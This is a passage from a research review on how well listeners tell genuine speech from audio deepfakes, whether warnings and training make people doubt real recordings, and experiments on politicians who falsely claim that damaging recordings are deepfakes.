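How often people call real speech fake can depend heavily on which collection the clips come from. In *Better Be Computer or I’m Dumb*, Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024) tested 1,212 people on clips from three collections. Three people judged each clip, and the majority called 23% of the real clips in WaveFake fake, compared with 15% in ASVspoof2021 and 3% in FakeAVCeleb, which takes its real speech from YouTube videos of celebrities. WaveFake's real English speech comes from LJSpeech, one of the collections that Müller and Choong added. The eight-point gap between WaveFake and ASVspoof2021 is nearly as large as the fall in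 accuracy on real speech between the two games.

Some of that fall could therefore be due to the new recordings rather than a change in listeners' attitudes. The In-The-Wild clips might have had the opposite effect if listeners accept speech recorded outside a studio as readily as they accepted the celebrity clips. Müller and Choong's released data include the source of each real clip, so breaking down the results by collection could largely settle the question.

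The players were also self-selected. They were mostly young, they listened on whatever equipment they had, and some may have played both games. They know from the game's name, Spot the Audio Deepfake, to listen for fakes, and they soon learn from the feedback that about half the clips are fake. The 35.9% figure therefore isn't a reliable estimate of how often they reject real recordings in daily life.

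Nobody asked the players what they knew about deepfakes. Greater awareness could plausibly explain why they leaned towards "fake", since publicity about voice cloning grew between 2021 and 2026, but the fakes also improved over those years. The closest measure of knowledge was a question about computing skill, which is a poor substitute for deepfake literacy. In 2021, the answers showed no relationship with accuracy. In 2026, self-rated experts had a median accuracy of 72%, compared with about 67% for everyone else. Neither study reports the experts' accuracy on real speech alone.

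### Most other listeners lean towards "real"

In most other recent tests, listeners leaned towards answering "real" instead. They should have leaned towards "fake" if publicity had made people generally suspicious of recorded voices.

Warren and colleagues asked participants whether each clip was human or computer generated, avoiding the word "deepfake" because they thought it might bias people. Each participant judged 20 clips and received no feedback. In all three collections, participants mistook fakes for real speech more often than real speech for fake.

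San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, tested 28 Spanish and 26 Japanese listeners on 40 real clips and 40 clones made with ElevenLabs. Each clone used the same words as a real clip. The listeners were right 59.1% of the time and did better on real speech than on clones. They still called about 34% of the real clips artificial, averaged over both groups and all types of clip.

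Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, cloned the voices of four American and British newsreaders and tested 30 people in a laboratory. After listening to a sample of each newsreader's real voice, participants correctly identified 70% of the real clips and 63% of the clones. Doing a simple number task at the same time made no significant difference. When the voices played over news footage that didn't show the speaker or give any visual clue to the answer, accuracy rose to 78% on real speech and 71% on clones. Each person judged only eight of these clips, and heard them at the end of the session, so practice may have helped.

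The table puts these results beside those of the game. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the percentages.

| Test | Real speech called fake | Fakes called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2021 | 27.3% | 72.9% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 | 35.9% | 71.2% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| Warren and colleagues, WaveFake | 23% | 62% | 1.04 | +0.22 |
| Warren and colleagues, ASVspoof2021 | 15% | 67% | 1.48 | +0.30 |
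| Warren and colleagues, FakeAVCeleb | 3% | 76% | 2.59 | +0.59 |
| San Segundo and colleagues | 34% | 52% | 0.46 | +0.18 |
| Gohsen and colleagues, sound only | 30% | 63% | 0.86 | +0.10 |
| Gohsen and colleagues, with footage | 22% | 71% | 1.33 | +0.11 |

Warren and colleagues report majority votes, which reduce the effect of individual mistakes. If all the real WaveFake clips were equally hard, a majority-vote error rate of 23% would correspond to about 31% for a single listener, which is much closer to the other results.

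San Segundo's listeners and the 2026 players called almost the same share of real speech fake, although the players leaned toward suspicion and San Segundo's Spanish and Japanese listeners were fairly trusting. Those listeners could hardly tell the clones from real voices, so many of the voices they called "artificial" were real. A high false-alarm rate is therefore weak evidence of cynicism. As fakes improve, the rate can rise even among listeners who tend to believe recordings.

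It isn't clear why only the 2026 players leaned towards "fake". The game's feedback may have contributed, since people who keep learning that a convincing voice was synthetic have reason to become warier, and the other tests in the table gave no such feedback. But the 2021 game gave the same feedback, and its players didn't lean either way. Perhaps feedback makes people warier only when the fakes often fool them.

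Other results are harder to use because they don't separate mistaking real speech for fake from mistaking fake speech for real. A survey by Sun and colleagues cites a 2025 study by Barrington and colleagues in which participants judged whether a voice was AI-generated and were correct about 60% of the time. The survey gives no separate error rate for real voices. Müller and Choong cite a review of 56 studies in which accuracy on audio averaged 62%, but that average also combines the two kinds of error.

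### What makes a real voice sound fake

Listeners' explanations suggest that many judge a voice by what they think computers can do. Warren and colleagues collected more than 24,000 comments. Some participants thought that a computer couldn't produce a convincing accent or a speech impediment, so they took either as proof of a human speaker. Laughter or another voice in the background persuaded others. These beliefs keep some genuine recordings from being called fake, but they grow less useful as synthesis systems become able to imitate the same features.

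Poor sound made some listeners think a clip was fake and others think it was real. One participant took background noise for the static of a computer. Another heard stutter and clipping (distortion from sound too loud for the equipment) and described the speaker as "very robotic". San Segundo's listeners who mentioned background noise or the pop of breath on a microphone judged the voice to be real, and they were right every time, though there were only seven such comments. A leaked phone call is likely to have noise, distortion and an ordinary regional accent, and these results don't show which would affect listeners' judgments most.

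The kind of speech also affected how often people called real recordings fake. San Segundo's Spanish listeners called 22.5% of real Spanish interviews fake, and the Japanese listeners called 19.6% of real Japanese interviews fake. For both groups, the rates were 34–40% for real interviews in the other language and 35–37% for real audiobooks in their own. Hesitations, pauses and laughter helped people recognise real speech, and a reader in a studio produces fewer of them.

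This is mildly reassuring about leaked conversations, which are usually unscripted. But San Segundo and colleagues left out any clip with background noise, poor sound, interruptions or political content, which are much of what makes leaked tapes hard to judge.

Political content may itself make listeners more suspicious. Gohsen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more listeners judged a clip fake if it mentioned a political candidate. Some of their own participants called a clip fake because the news in it seemed implausible, although the real and cloned voices read the same news. If people judge leaked tapes the same way, they should doubt a genuine tape of a politician saying something outrageous more than a listening test with neutral sentences would predict.

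The cues listeners rely on are not very dependable. *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), one of the best-known early studies, tested listeners in English and Mandarin. Sun and colleagues report that they caught 73% of the fakes. According to The Decoder's *Deepfake speech is getting too good*, listeners pointed to the same features, such as pauses and tone, whether they correctly accepted real speech or wrongly rejected it. The fakes in that test were behind the state of the art even then, so its accuracy figures are a poor guide to current systems. The finding about cues has held up better, as listeners in more recent tests also mention pauses and tone when explaining both right and wrong answers.

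### Scam calls

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people the openings of 16 scam calls. The commercial service Play.ht generated half of them, and two American men recorded the other half from the same scripts. The listeners' accuracy was only 37.5%.

Bhatti and colleagues conclude that people did reliably worse than guessing, but they also report a d′ of about zero. With equal numbers of real and fake clips and only two possible answers, a d′ of zero gives an accuracy of 50%. The likely explanation is that participants could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. If a quarter of answers were "unsure" and half of the rest were right, accuracy would be 37.5%. Participants were probably guessing when they gave a definite answer.

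For five of the eight human recordings, "AI" was the most common answer. The results for individual clips imply that 40% to 49% of all answers about human voices were "AI", a higher rate than in any of the larger tests. However, the human speakers were two strangers reading a script with every "um" written in, and some participants thought that organisations such as banks would use automated calls anyway. With two speakers and 22 listeners, the test is too small and unusual to indicate how people treat a real conversation.

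The study includes a rough measure of awareness, which is whether participants had attended a cybersecurity awareness programme. The nine of 22 who had attended one misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips, compared with 10 for the whole group. Gohsen and colleagues likewise found that people's self-rated experience with artificial voices didn't predict whether they answered correctly. Both results combine errors on real speech with errors on fakes.

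### Marking suspicious passages

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, found that listeners rejected real speech far less often in a different kind of task. In December 2025 they asked people to act as moderators for a fictional social media platform and mark any part of a clip that sounded artificial. Of the 152 people who attempted the test, 47 passed the attention checks and had complete data. Each heard 20 clips: five real, five synthetic and ten that mixed the two.

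The participants marked only 3.6% of the real clips' running time as fake, but they also marked only 8.3% of the synthetic clips' running time. The method favours the answer "real" because it counts any unmarked passage as judged authentic. A participant who marks nothing, whether from trust, uncertainty or boredom, therefore gets a perfect score on real speech.

The 3.6% is also a share of running time, not of people, so it isn't comparable with the false-alarm rates in the other tests. Participants could flag a single suspicious moment, and the scoring extended the flag by 0.2 seconds on each side, so one flag on a ten-second clip would cover about 4% of it. The result could mean that a few people marked long passages or that most people placed one flag on each real clip.

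In clips that mixed real and synthetic speech, participants marked 11.4% of the real passages as fake, about three times the rate for clips that were entirely real. Part of the increase may come from marks that extended beyond a neighbouring synthetic passage. Hearing one suspicious moment may also make people doubt the genuine speech around it. If so, a harmless cut or a change of microphone in a leaked tape could make listeners doubt the rest of the recording.

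Participants also rated the quality of every clip, and real speech scored best on every measure, including how expressive and unmechanical it sounded. They seem to have heard a difference but didn't use it when marking the clips. Half of the participants had read that a hostile group was targeting the platform's users, but this had no reliable effect on how accurately they marked the clips.

### Recognising the speaker

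Someone who denies a recording may say that the voice isn't theirs, which invites listeners to compare it with speeches and interviews they have heard before. Tang and Groh (2026) tested this kind of comparison in *VIPBench*. They played 1,290 people pairs of recordings of 100 public figures and asked whether both came from the same person. They did not ask whether either recording was fake.

When listeners heard two real recordings of one speaker from different occasions, 31% of their answers were "different", compared with 9% when both clips came from the same recording. A person's voice evidently varies enough between occasions to mislead many listeners. When a real recording was paired with a clone of the same speaker, 41% of answers were "different", so listeners accepted real pairs from different occasions only slightly more often than pairs that included a clone.

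Ordinary changes in the voice thus give some help to a speaker who insists that a genuine tape doesn't sound like them. In most trials, though, the listeners could not name the speaker. Tang and Groh cite earlier research in which people made this mistake less often with voices they knew, so the excuse should work better for an obscure official than for a president heard on the news every night.

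## Experiments on warnings and training: does knowing more mean doubting more?

Listening tests measure how often people reject real speech, but not whether learning about deepfakes makes them do so. Researchers can test this by giving a warning or a lesson to a randomly chosen group and comparing how that group and the others judge genuine and fake items. The largest such experiments used video and still images. In the video experiments, a two-sentence warning made people more likely to call real footage fake, but no better at telling it from a deepfake. Lessons on specific clues worked better in the image experiments, though some also lowered belief in real images. The audio experiments are small, and no study seems to have tested whether doubt about genuine recordings keeps growing as people learn more.

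### General warnings

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, ran two online experiments with Americans in 2020. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Half saw the real video and half saw a deepfake version. Within each half, a random group read a warning above the clip that said computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes and that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake.

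The warning raised agreement by 0.5 points among people who saw the deepfake and by 0.73 points among those who saw the real video. The difference between these effects could easily be chance, so the warning did not clearly make viewers worse at telling the two versions apart, which they could not do without it either. The warning produced blanket doubt, lowering belief in the real video at least as much as belief in the fake.

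The second experiment used only a real clip, from a 2002 debate in which the Republican politician Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The 1,925 participants all knew that Romney was a Republican, so the promise was likely to surprise them. Among those who read the warning, 34.6% agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 24.2% of those who did not. The warned group was also 14.1 percentage points less likely to mark as true that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion.

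The rise of about ten points is the most direct estimate available of how much a warning increases disbelief in something genuine, but it may overstate the effect of ordinary awareness of deepfakes. The warning appeared directly above the clip, so viewers could reasonably take it as a hint about that clip, much like a label, whereas people usually learn about deepfakes from the news, long before they encounter a particular recording. Ternovski and colleagues also chose statements that viewers might plausibly think were fabricated, so the result is more relevant to leaked tapes, which tend to be surprising, than to recordings in general. However, people hear about deepfakes many times, and repeated warnings might have a larger effect than one.

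A warning can also leave people undecided. Ternovski and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Vaccari and Chadwick, who concluded that deepfakes make people uncertain more than they deceive them. That finding is about watching deepfakes rather than reading warnings about them, but the warning experiments also allowed an undecided answer. The warning raised the share of viewers who neither agreed nor disagreed that the video was fake from 32.1% to 38.9% for the essential-oils deepfake, but lowered it from 45.9% to 40.6% for the real Romney clip. So the warning moved some viewers of the Romney clip to outright disbelief, not just to suspended judgement.

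Experiments on written news have found similar side effects. Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023), in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, found that warnings about the threat of misinformation could make accurate news seem less credible. Hoes and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. These lowered belief in false claims but also in true ones.

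### Whether results from video apply to audio

Barari, Lucas and Munger give some reason to think that audio and video are comparable in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. They showed Americans invented political scandals as video, audio or text, and people found the deepfake videos about as credible as the other two. The two experiments involved 5,724 people in the autumn of 2020, according to WashU's press release *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. However, they tested belief in fakes, and the results might be different for doubt about genuine audio. The audio also wasn't cloned speech, since *Warning* notes that Barari and colleagues used actors.

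In their second experiment, participants sorted real political videos from deepfakes. Party loyalty distorted judgments of the real videos most, according to PoliSciData's summary of the study, *Deepfakes Fool Voters — But Not More Than Headlines or Audio*. Lucas, one of the researchers, says in the press release that people are more likely to doubt a scandal if it reflects badly on their own party. Chesney and Citron expected this, and it means an effect that averages ten points could be much larger among a politician's supporters. Ternovski and colleagues had planned to test for this but could not, because Romney had become too divisive among Republicans by the time of their second experiment.

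### Lists of clues

A lesson on what fakes look or sound like could improve discernment in a way that a general warning can't. The most informative test of this used images. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons or to no lesson, and analysed the answers of 1,112. They repeated the experiment with 600 new people and analysed the answers of 561.

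Three of the lessons taught the same five clues, such as merged fingers and impossible shadows. One described the clues in words, one added an example image for each, and one turned the examples into a game that awarded points for clicking on the error. A fourth lesson gave people ten images to judge, half of them real, and told them after each whether they were right. The fifth explained how AI generates images. Everyone then judged ten fake and five real images.

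In the main experiment, people who had no lesson caught 61.3% of the fakes and accepted 84.0% of the real images. In the repeat, those figures were 68.5% and 83.3%. The table gives the difference between each lesson and no lesson in percentage points, with the main experiment first. The change in discernment is the sum of the other two columns before rounding.

| Lesson | Fakes caught | Real images accepted | Discernment |
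|---|---|---|---|
| Clues in words | +7.5 / +11.3 | −1.0 / −5.6 | +6.5 / +5.6 |
| Clues with example images | +13.0 / +12.6 | −4.0 / −0.2 | +9.0 / +12.4 |
| Game | +4.4 / +9.2 | −2.6 / −8.5 | +1.8 / +0.7 |
| Practice with feedback | −1.3 / +0.7 | +0.3 / +1.7 | −1.0 / +2.4 |
| How AI makes images | +3.2 / +3.3 | 0.0 / −3.1 | +3.2 / +0.2 |

Clues with example images clearly raised discernment in both experiments. Clues in words also helped, although in the repeat people also rejected more real images, which offset about half of their gain on fakes. The game mostly made people more doubtful. In the repeat, players caught 9.2 points more fakes than people without a lesson but accepted 8.5 points fewer real images, so their discernment barely improved.

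Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons improved detection while maintaining trust in real images, but their evidence about trust is weak. They used an equivalence test, which can show that an effect is too small to matter, and set the limit at five points in either direction. Every result for real images in the main experiment was inconclusive. For clues with example images, the plausible range ran from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 9.2. A loss of nine points would be about as large as the effect of the warning on the Romney clip. The test did not rule out such a loss, and the repeat experiment did show a loss for the game.

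The gains also faded. Two weeks later, no lesson reliably affected how many fakes people caught in the main experiment, and only the lesson with example images did in the repeat.

One explanation for the lower accuracy on real images is that most lessons show only fakes. Geissler and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which training on the flaws of AI-generated faces made people more likely to call any face synthetic. Chen and colleagues thought the lack of real faces in the training was probably to blame, rather than the clues themselves. Someone who has seen unnatural skin only in fakes may not realise how often it appears in ordinary photographs. The same could happen with odd pauses in speech, which are common in genuine recordings.

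### A lesson on how fake speech sounds

The nearest equivalent for audio is a study of about 130 students at an American university, *Listening for Expert Identified Linguistic Features* (Bhalli, Naqvi and colleagues, 2024). Two specialists in language variation chose five clues to listen for: pitch, pauses, breathing, sound quality, and the small bursts of air in consonants such as "p" and "t". Six classes had a 15- to 20-minute lesson on these clues, with practice clips, while three classes read a short article about deepfakes instead. All the students judged the same 20 clips a month before and a month after the lesson or article. They could answer "unsure", but this counted as wrong.

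The students who had the lesson became no better at recognising fakes, and their accuracy on real clips rose by only 3 points, which could be chance. Those who read the article improved by 3 points on fakes and by 10 points on real clips, and the gain on real clips was statistically significant. Reading about deepfakes was therefore associated with more belief in real speech, the opposite of the video warnings' effect.

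That result is based on very few answers. Only four of the 20 clips were real, and the comparison group had only 32 students, so a 10-point gain amounts to about 13 extra correct answers. The study also had no group without any information, so we can't separate the effect of the article from that of hearing the clips a second time. The researchers assigned whole classes to groups and do not say the assignment was random.

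Bhalli and colleagues suspect that the lesson made students more sceptical. Among the clips that trained students had been unsure about before the lesson, they correctly identified 85% of the fakes afterwards but only about 20% of the real ones. Answering "fake" to nearly every doubtful clip would produce much the same figures. Since 80% of the clips were fake, doing so would also have been a good strategy in this test.

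Trained students gave fewer "unsure" answers and got more of their initially uncertain clips right, which Sun and colleagues cite as evidence that training in clues can help. But students who had only read an article improved more, and the trained students improved mainly on fakes. For genuine audio, the study doesn't support teaching clues and is weak evidence against it.

### Listening to labelled examples

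A trainer can play examples and let listeners work out the difference themselves, instead of describing clues. In *Warning*, half of the 529 participants first heard five clips that they knew were synthetic. The other half listed uses for synthetic speech and said whether they expected it to be good or bad for society. The examples raised accuracy by 3.8 points on a scale that gave more credit for confident correct answers.

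*Warning* does not report separately how the examples affected judgments of real clips, but it does give the probability that listeners find a randomly chosen fake more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip. This measure is calculated from their answers and confidence ratings, and a general tendency to answer "fake" cannot inflate it. Among people who judged one clip at a time, it was 73.8% without the examples and 75.5% with them, which corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 0.90 to 0.98 if the usual bell-curve assumptions hold. The examples therefore probably improved discernment, but only very slightly. The comparison can't show the effect of awareness itself, because the group without examples had also just been thinking about synthetic speech.

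Listening to more labelled speech does not seem to have helped much more. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, tested 30 Mandarin speakers before and after they heard about 12 minutes of stories labelled "human" or "AI". In each test the participants judged 297 sentences, a third of them human and the rest from two versions of a voice-cloning system. Their ability to tell human from AI speech rose from a d′ of 0.38 to 0.54, a change that could be due to chance.

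The response criterion moved much more, by about one standard deviation of the differences between participants. Yang and colleagues report that it rose whether they counted human or AI speech as the signal. Both can't be true, because a listener with two possible answers who becomes less ready to say "human" must become readier to say "AI". Their explanation is that listeners had learned that most of the clips were AI-generated and so gave that answer more often. If so, the main effect of the 12 minutes of training was to make people more doubtful.

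The doubt was reasonable in this test. Two-thirds of the sentences were synthetic and d′ was only 0.54, so a listener trying to get the most answers right should have labelled about 85% of the human sentences as AI. Participants in an experiment with many fakes can therefore learn a level of suspicion that is correct only within that experiment.

Yang and colleagues also recorded participants' brain activity and found that responses to human and AI speech differed after the training but not before it. They take this as a sign that better training could teach people to use differences their hearing already picks up. That is possible, but they did not test anyone after longer training, and they had no untrained group to show whether simply hearing several hundred sentences would have had the same effect.

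### Practice with feedback

Feedback on both real and fake items should protect against blanket doubt, since people learn when they have wrongly rejected a genuine one. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, had 110 people judge 40 short videos with sound, half of them real, and told them the right answer after each one. They then judged the same videos again in a new order. Later, they did the same with another 40 videos. Some of the fakes in the first set had altered sound, some had altered pictures and some had both.

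| | First viewing | Second viewing |
|---|---|---|
| First set: fakes missed | 49.0% | 38.8% |
| First set: real videos called fake | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| Second set: fakes missed | 53.4% | 38.6% |
| Second set: real videos called fake | 27.6% | 25.1% |

People missed far fewer fakes and rejected about as many real videos as before. Hashmi and colleagues say that these error rates can't separate better discrimination from a greater readiness to answer "fake". Applying the formulas for d′ (discrimination) and c (here, the leaning toward "real") to the averages separates the two roughly. d′ rose from 0.72 to 0.95 in the first set and from 0.51 to 0.96 in the second, while c fell from +0.33 to +0.19 and from +0.34 to +0.19. Participants became better at telling the videos apart and also less inclined to answer "real". Had their leaning stayed the same, they should have rejected only about 21% of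 the real videos in each set, but their greater readiness to answer "fake" offset that improvement.

This improvement does not prove that the participants learned a general skill. They had already been told the answer for every video they saw the second time, so some of the improvement must come from memory. No group watched the videos twice without feedback.

Geissler and colleagues tested participants on new images and found that ten rounds of feedback made little difference to either kind of error. Players of the 2026 listening game improved with practice, which suggests that feedback can help with new audio clips, but Müller and Choong had no comparison group that played without it. On the present evidence, feedback on a balanced set of real and fake items is the form of training least likely to reduce belief in genuine ones, but it is doubtful that a short course of it has any other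 benefit.

### Games that teach the tricks of misinformation

In *Bad News*, the best-known inoculation game, players pretend to be producers of fake news and learn how these producers manipulate an audience. *Good News about Bad News* (2020) reports a randomised trial in which playing the game changed how reliable people thought misleading headlines were by an average of 0.6 standard deviations, a fairly large effect.

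Players who had become suspicious of every headline would also give misleading headlines lower ratings. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, reanalysed earlier experiments with methods from signal detection theory. They concluded that players had become more likely to call headlines false, whether or not they were, and no better at telling true from false. In a later experiment, reported in *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) also found no evidence that the game helped people tell true Indian headlines from fake ones.

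These games concern written news, but their history justifies caution about similar claims for deepfakes. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun describes an experiment in which written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot fake video and audio of politicians. That improvement is useful only if people don't also reject more genuine recordings. In the repeat experiment by Geissler and colleagues, players of the image game did reject more genuine images.

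### Advice on checking the source

All the lessons so far direct attention to the item itself. People can also learn to check outside information, such as who published a recording and whether independent reporters have confirmed it. Geissler and colleagues cite studies in which this kind of training improved people's discernment of written misinformation. They chose not to teach it themselves because checking every suspicious item takes time and effort. Ternovski and colleagues suggest that future training should draw attention to the source of a video.

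No experiment appears to have tested this advice on genuine and fake audio. In theory it has an advantage over lists of clues, because a successful check can raise belief in a real recording, while the absence of an odd pause proves very little. It also won't become outdated as voice cloning improves. But an authentic leak may have no identifiable source and no confirmation for days. A listener who follows the advice would then withhold belief, which is sensible but is also what a politician trying to discredit the leak would want.

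### Knowing about deepfakes and being able to spot them

The warning told people that deepfakes exist, which made them more doubtful but no better at telling real from fake. Other results also suggest that knowing about fakes and being able to detect them are largely separate. In both experiments by Geissler and colleagues, learning how AI generates images had no reliable effect on how many fakes people caught. For audio, Watson, Khanjani and Janeja (2021), in *Audio Deepfake Perceptions in College Going Populations*, found that students unfamiliar with deepfakes judged clips more accurately than students who knew what they were. That finding deserves little weight because only 53 students took part, few of them were new to the term, and they heard only two real clips. Still, it gives no sign that familiarity with deepfakes helps.

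The experiments by Barari and colleagues seem to support the opposite conclusion. According to PoliSciData, people with more general knowledge of politics and digital technology were better at telling real political videos from deepfakes, and this mattered more than any short prompt. But the researchers measured that knowledge rather than teaching it. People who have it may also differ in education or in how carefully they answer surveys. They may also have recognised some of the real events, which would help them accept genuine footage even if they had no skill at spotting fakes.

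Skill in one medium may not carry over to another. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026) tested the same people on both faces and voices and found no significant link between their performance on the two. Breathing was the only feature that helped participants judge voices, and smoothness of the skin was the only one that helped with faces. The success of illustrated clues for images is therefore weak evidence that a similar lesson would work for speech, which may offer fewer reliable clues to teach.

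People with some training may also overrate their ability. After two rounds of feedback, participants in *Fooling the Mind Twice* rated their confidence at about 77% on average, about 12 points above their accuracy. An overconfident listener who has decided that a genuine recording sounds fake has little reason to check.

### How doubt changes with the amount people know

The interventions affected doubt differently, so these experiments don't support a single estimate of how much doubt each increase in deepfake literacy adds. Compared with no intervention, the change in how many people mistook genuine material for fake ranged from a rise of about ten points, after the warning on the Romney clip, to a fall of about two points, after feedback on images in the repeat experiment. The warning taught the least and produced the largest rise, which fits the Bayesian model described earlier, in which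 awareness without skill lowers belief in genuine recordings. But the warning and the lessons involved different media, participants and questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Comparing the three image lessons that shared the same clues comes closer to testing whether more instruction creates more doubt. One lesson gave only words, one added examples and one added practice at finding errors. Acceptance of real images showed no steady trend across these lessons in either experiment. It was 83.0%, 80.0% and 81.4% in the main experiment, and 77.7%, 83.1% and 74.8% in the repeat.

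To answer the question properly, researchers would need a dose-response study, which gives different groups different amounts of the same treatment. In 2022, Ternovski and colleagues called for research on the effect of "dosage", but no such study of genuine and fake audio appears to exist. Researchers could randomly assign listeners to no lesson, ten minutes, half an hour or several sessions over a month. They would have to measure knowledge and skill separately, because a longer lesson might increase one and not the other. They should also ask people how common they think fakes are, before and after, and test them again some weeks later.

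The proportion of fakes matters just as much. Fakes made up half of the items in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, two-thirds in the experiments by Yang and Geissler and their colleagues, and four-fifths in the one by Bhalli and colleagues. A realistic test might use one in ten or fewer. Ideally, listeners would not know at first that the study was about deepfakes. Ternovski and colleagues did this with their unwarned viewers by asking about the politician first and mentioning deepfakes only at the end.

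Such a study would be large but possible. Suppose untrained listeners call 30% of genuine recordings fake, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%. They would need about 1,370 independent answers about genuine recordings in each group. But answers from the same person tend to be similar. If each listener hears 18 genuine clips and two fakes, and the correlation between one person's answers is a modest 0.1, each group needs about 200 listeners. Each group would then give only about 400 answers about fakes, enough to detect a change of roughly nine percentage points in the share caught. The groups would have to be several times larger to show whether a longer lesson brought a smaller gain in discernment along with the extra doubt.

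## Experiments on politicians who falsely claim a deepfake

Unlike the researchers who gave the warnings in the experiments above, a politician who calls a damaging recording fake has an obvious motive to lie, and an audience may discount the denial for that reason. Two research teams have tested such denials, with conflicting results for video. In the American experiments, false denials helped politicians against written reports of a scandal but mostly not against video. In a smaller German experiment, they also appeared to work against video, but the researchers compared them with an apology, which admits guilt. No published experiment appears to have tested a false denial of an audio-only recording.

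### Five experiments in the United States

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, report five online experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had made an offensive remark, usually about race, gender or identity. The researchers chose two Democrats, Jesse Jackson and John Murtha, and two Republicans, Tim James and Todd Akin, partly because none was still active in politics. Some participants watched a subtitled video of the remark, about ten seconds long, while others read a transcript of it.

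Some participants then read a response that the researchers had written and attributed to the politician. An "uncertainty denial" called the story false, or the video a deepfake, and added that "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". A "rallying denial" blamed the politician's enemies. It said "my opponents would say anything to hurt me" and appealed to supporters to stay loyal, in the wording given in Williamson's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*. The comparison group saw no response, as if the politician had kept silent.

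Participants said how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the four answers into one index. They ran the full design with 2,503 people in February 2021 and repeated it with 4,432 in November 2022. The table gives the change in support compared with silence, in standard deviations. A gain of 0.2 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

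| | Uncertainty denial | Rallying denial |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Video, November 2022 | no significant change | +0.14 |

In 2021, about 44% of people who read the transcript and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with between 32% and 34% of those who read a denial. In 2022, the figures were 58% for those who saw no response and about 49% for those who read a denial.

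Denials also helped politicians with voters of the other party, mostly by softening their opposition. In November 2022, 72% of these voters strongly disagreed that they would support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 55% after an uncertainty denial and 59% after a rallying denial. Support rose only from 3% for the silent politician to 6% after an uncertainty denial and 4% after a rallying denial. The gain from a rallying denial was larger among the politician's own party (0.28) than among the other party (0.17), as expected if it gives supporters an excuse, but the difference was not significant among participants who passed the attention checks.

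The results for video do not rule out a modest benefit from denials. *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* gives the November 2022 estimates for an index of support that excludes donations. The uncertainty denial raised support by 0.06 after video, with a margin of error of about 0.10, compared with 0.25 after text.

After a video, the politicians said that the clip was a deepfake, but after a transcript they said only that the story was false and misleading. Schiff and colleagues point out that the deepfake claim may be harder to believe because it implies that somebody went to the trouble of making a fake. Some of the gap between text and video could come from this difference in wording.

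### Support can rise without much change in belief

The American experiments give only partial support for the idea that a politician earns a liar's dividend by persuading people that the recording is fake. In three of the four that compared a denial with silence, denials had no significant effect on belief in the scandal. The fourth, a text-only experiment with 2,838 people in November 2022, used a clearer question about whether the politician "really said" the words. Of those who saw no response, 44% believed the politician had said them, compared with 36% after an uncertainty denial and 35% after a rallying denial.

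The earlier null results may be due to a vague question, since "I believe the story" could refer to the scandal or to the politician's account of it. But Schiff and colleagues suggest that support may also rise because a politician who attacks a report looks strong or seems to share voters' dislike of the media. In their April 2021 experiment, people who believed the denial were no less likely than others to believe the scandal, which is hard to explain if they were reasoning consistently.

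Conversely, a recording can affect how people judge someone even if they believe it is fake. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) describes three experiments in which people watched a fake confession to a crime or moral offence, in some cases after a warning that it was a deepfake. As the title indicates, the video continued to influence viewers despite the warning. A politician could therefore convince voters that a tape is fake and still lose some of their goodwill.

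None of the four experiments found that a denial lowered trust in the media compared with silence. Only 23% to 33% of participants in the comparison groups trusted the media, so trust had limited room to fall, and each participant saw only one or two scandals. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of hearing such denials for years.

### Does mentioning misinformation help?

Any denial is likely to work better than silence, so comparing the two is a weak test. If false denials work because people are aware of fakes, a politician who invokes misinformation should do better than one who simply says "I never said that". Schiff and colleagues tested this in October 2021 with 2,996 people, who all read about the scandal in text. The politician responded with an uncertainty denial, a plain denial that did not mention misinformation, or an apology.

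Compared with an apology, the uncertainty denial raised support by 0.10 standard deviations, while the plain denial did not raise it significantly. However, the difference between the two denials was only 0.06 and could easily be due to chance. Most of what politicians gained over silence in the other experiments may therefore be the ordinary benefit of denying an accusation, which liars had long before deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues suggest that plain denials may also have become more effective because audiences now think of misinformation without a prompt, but their experiment can't test this.

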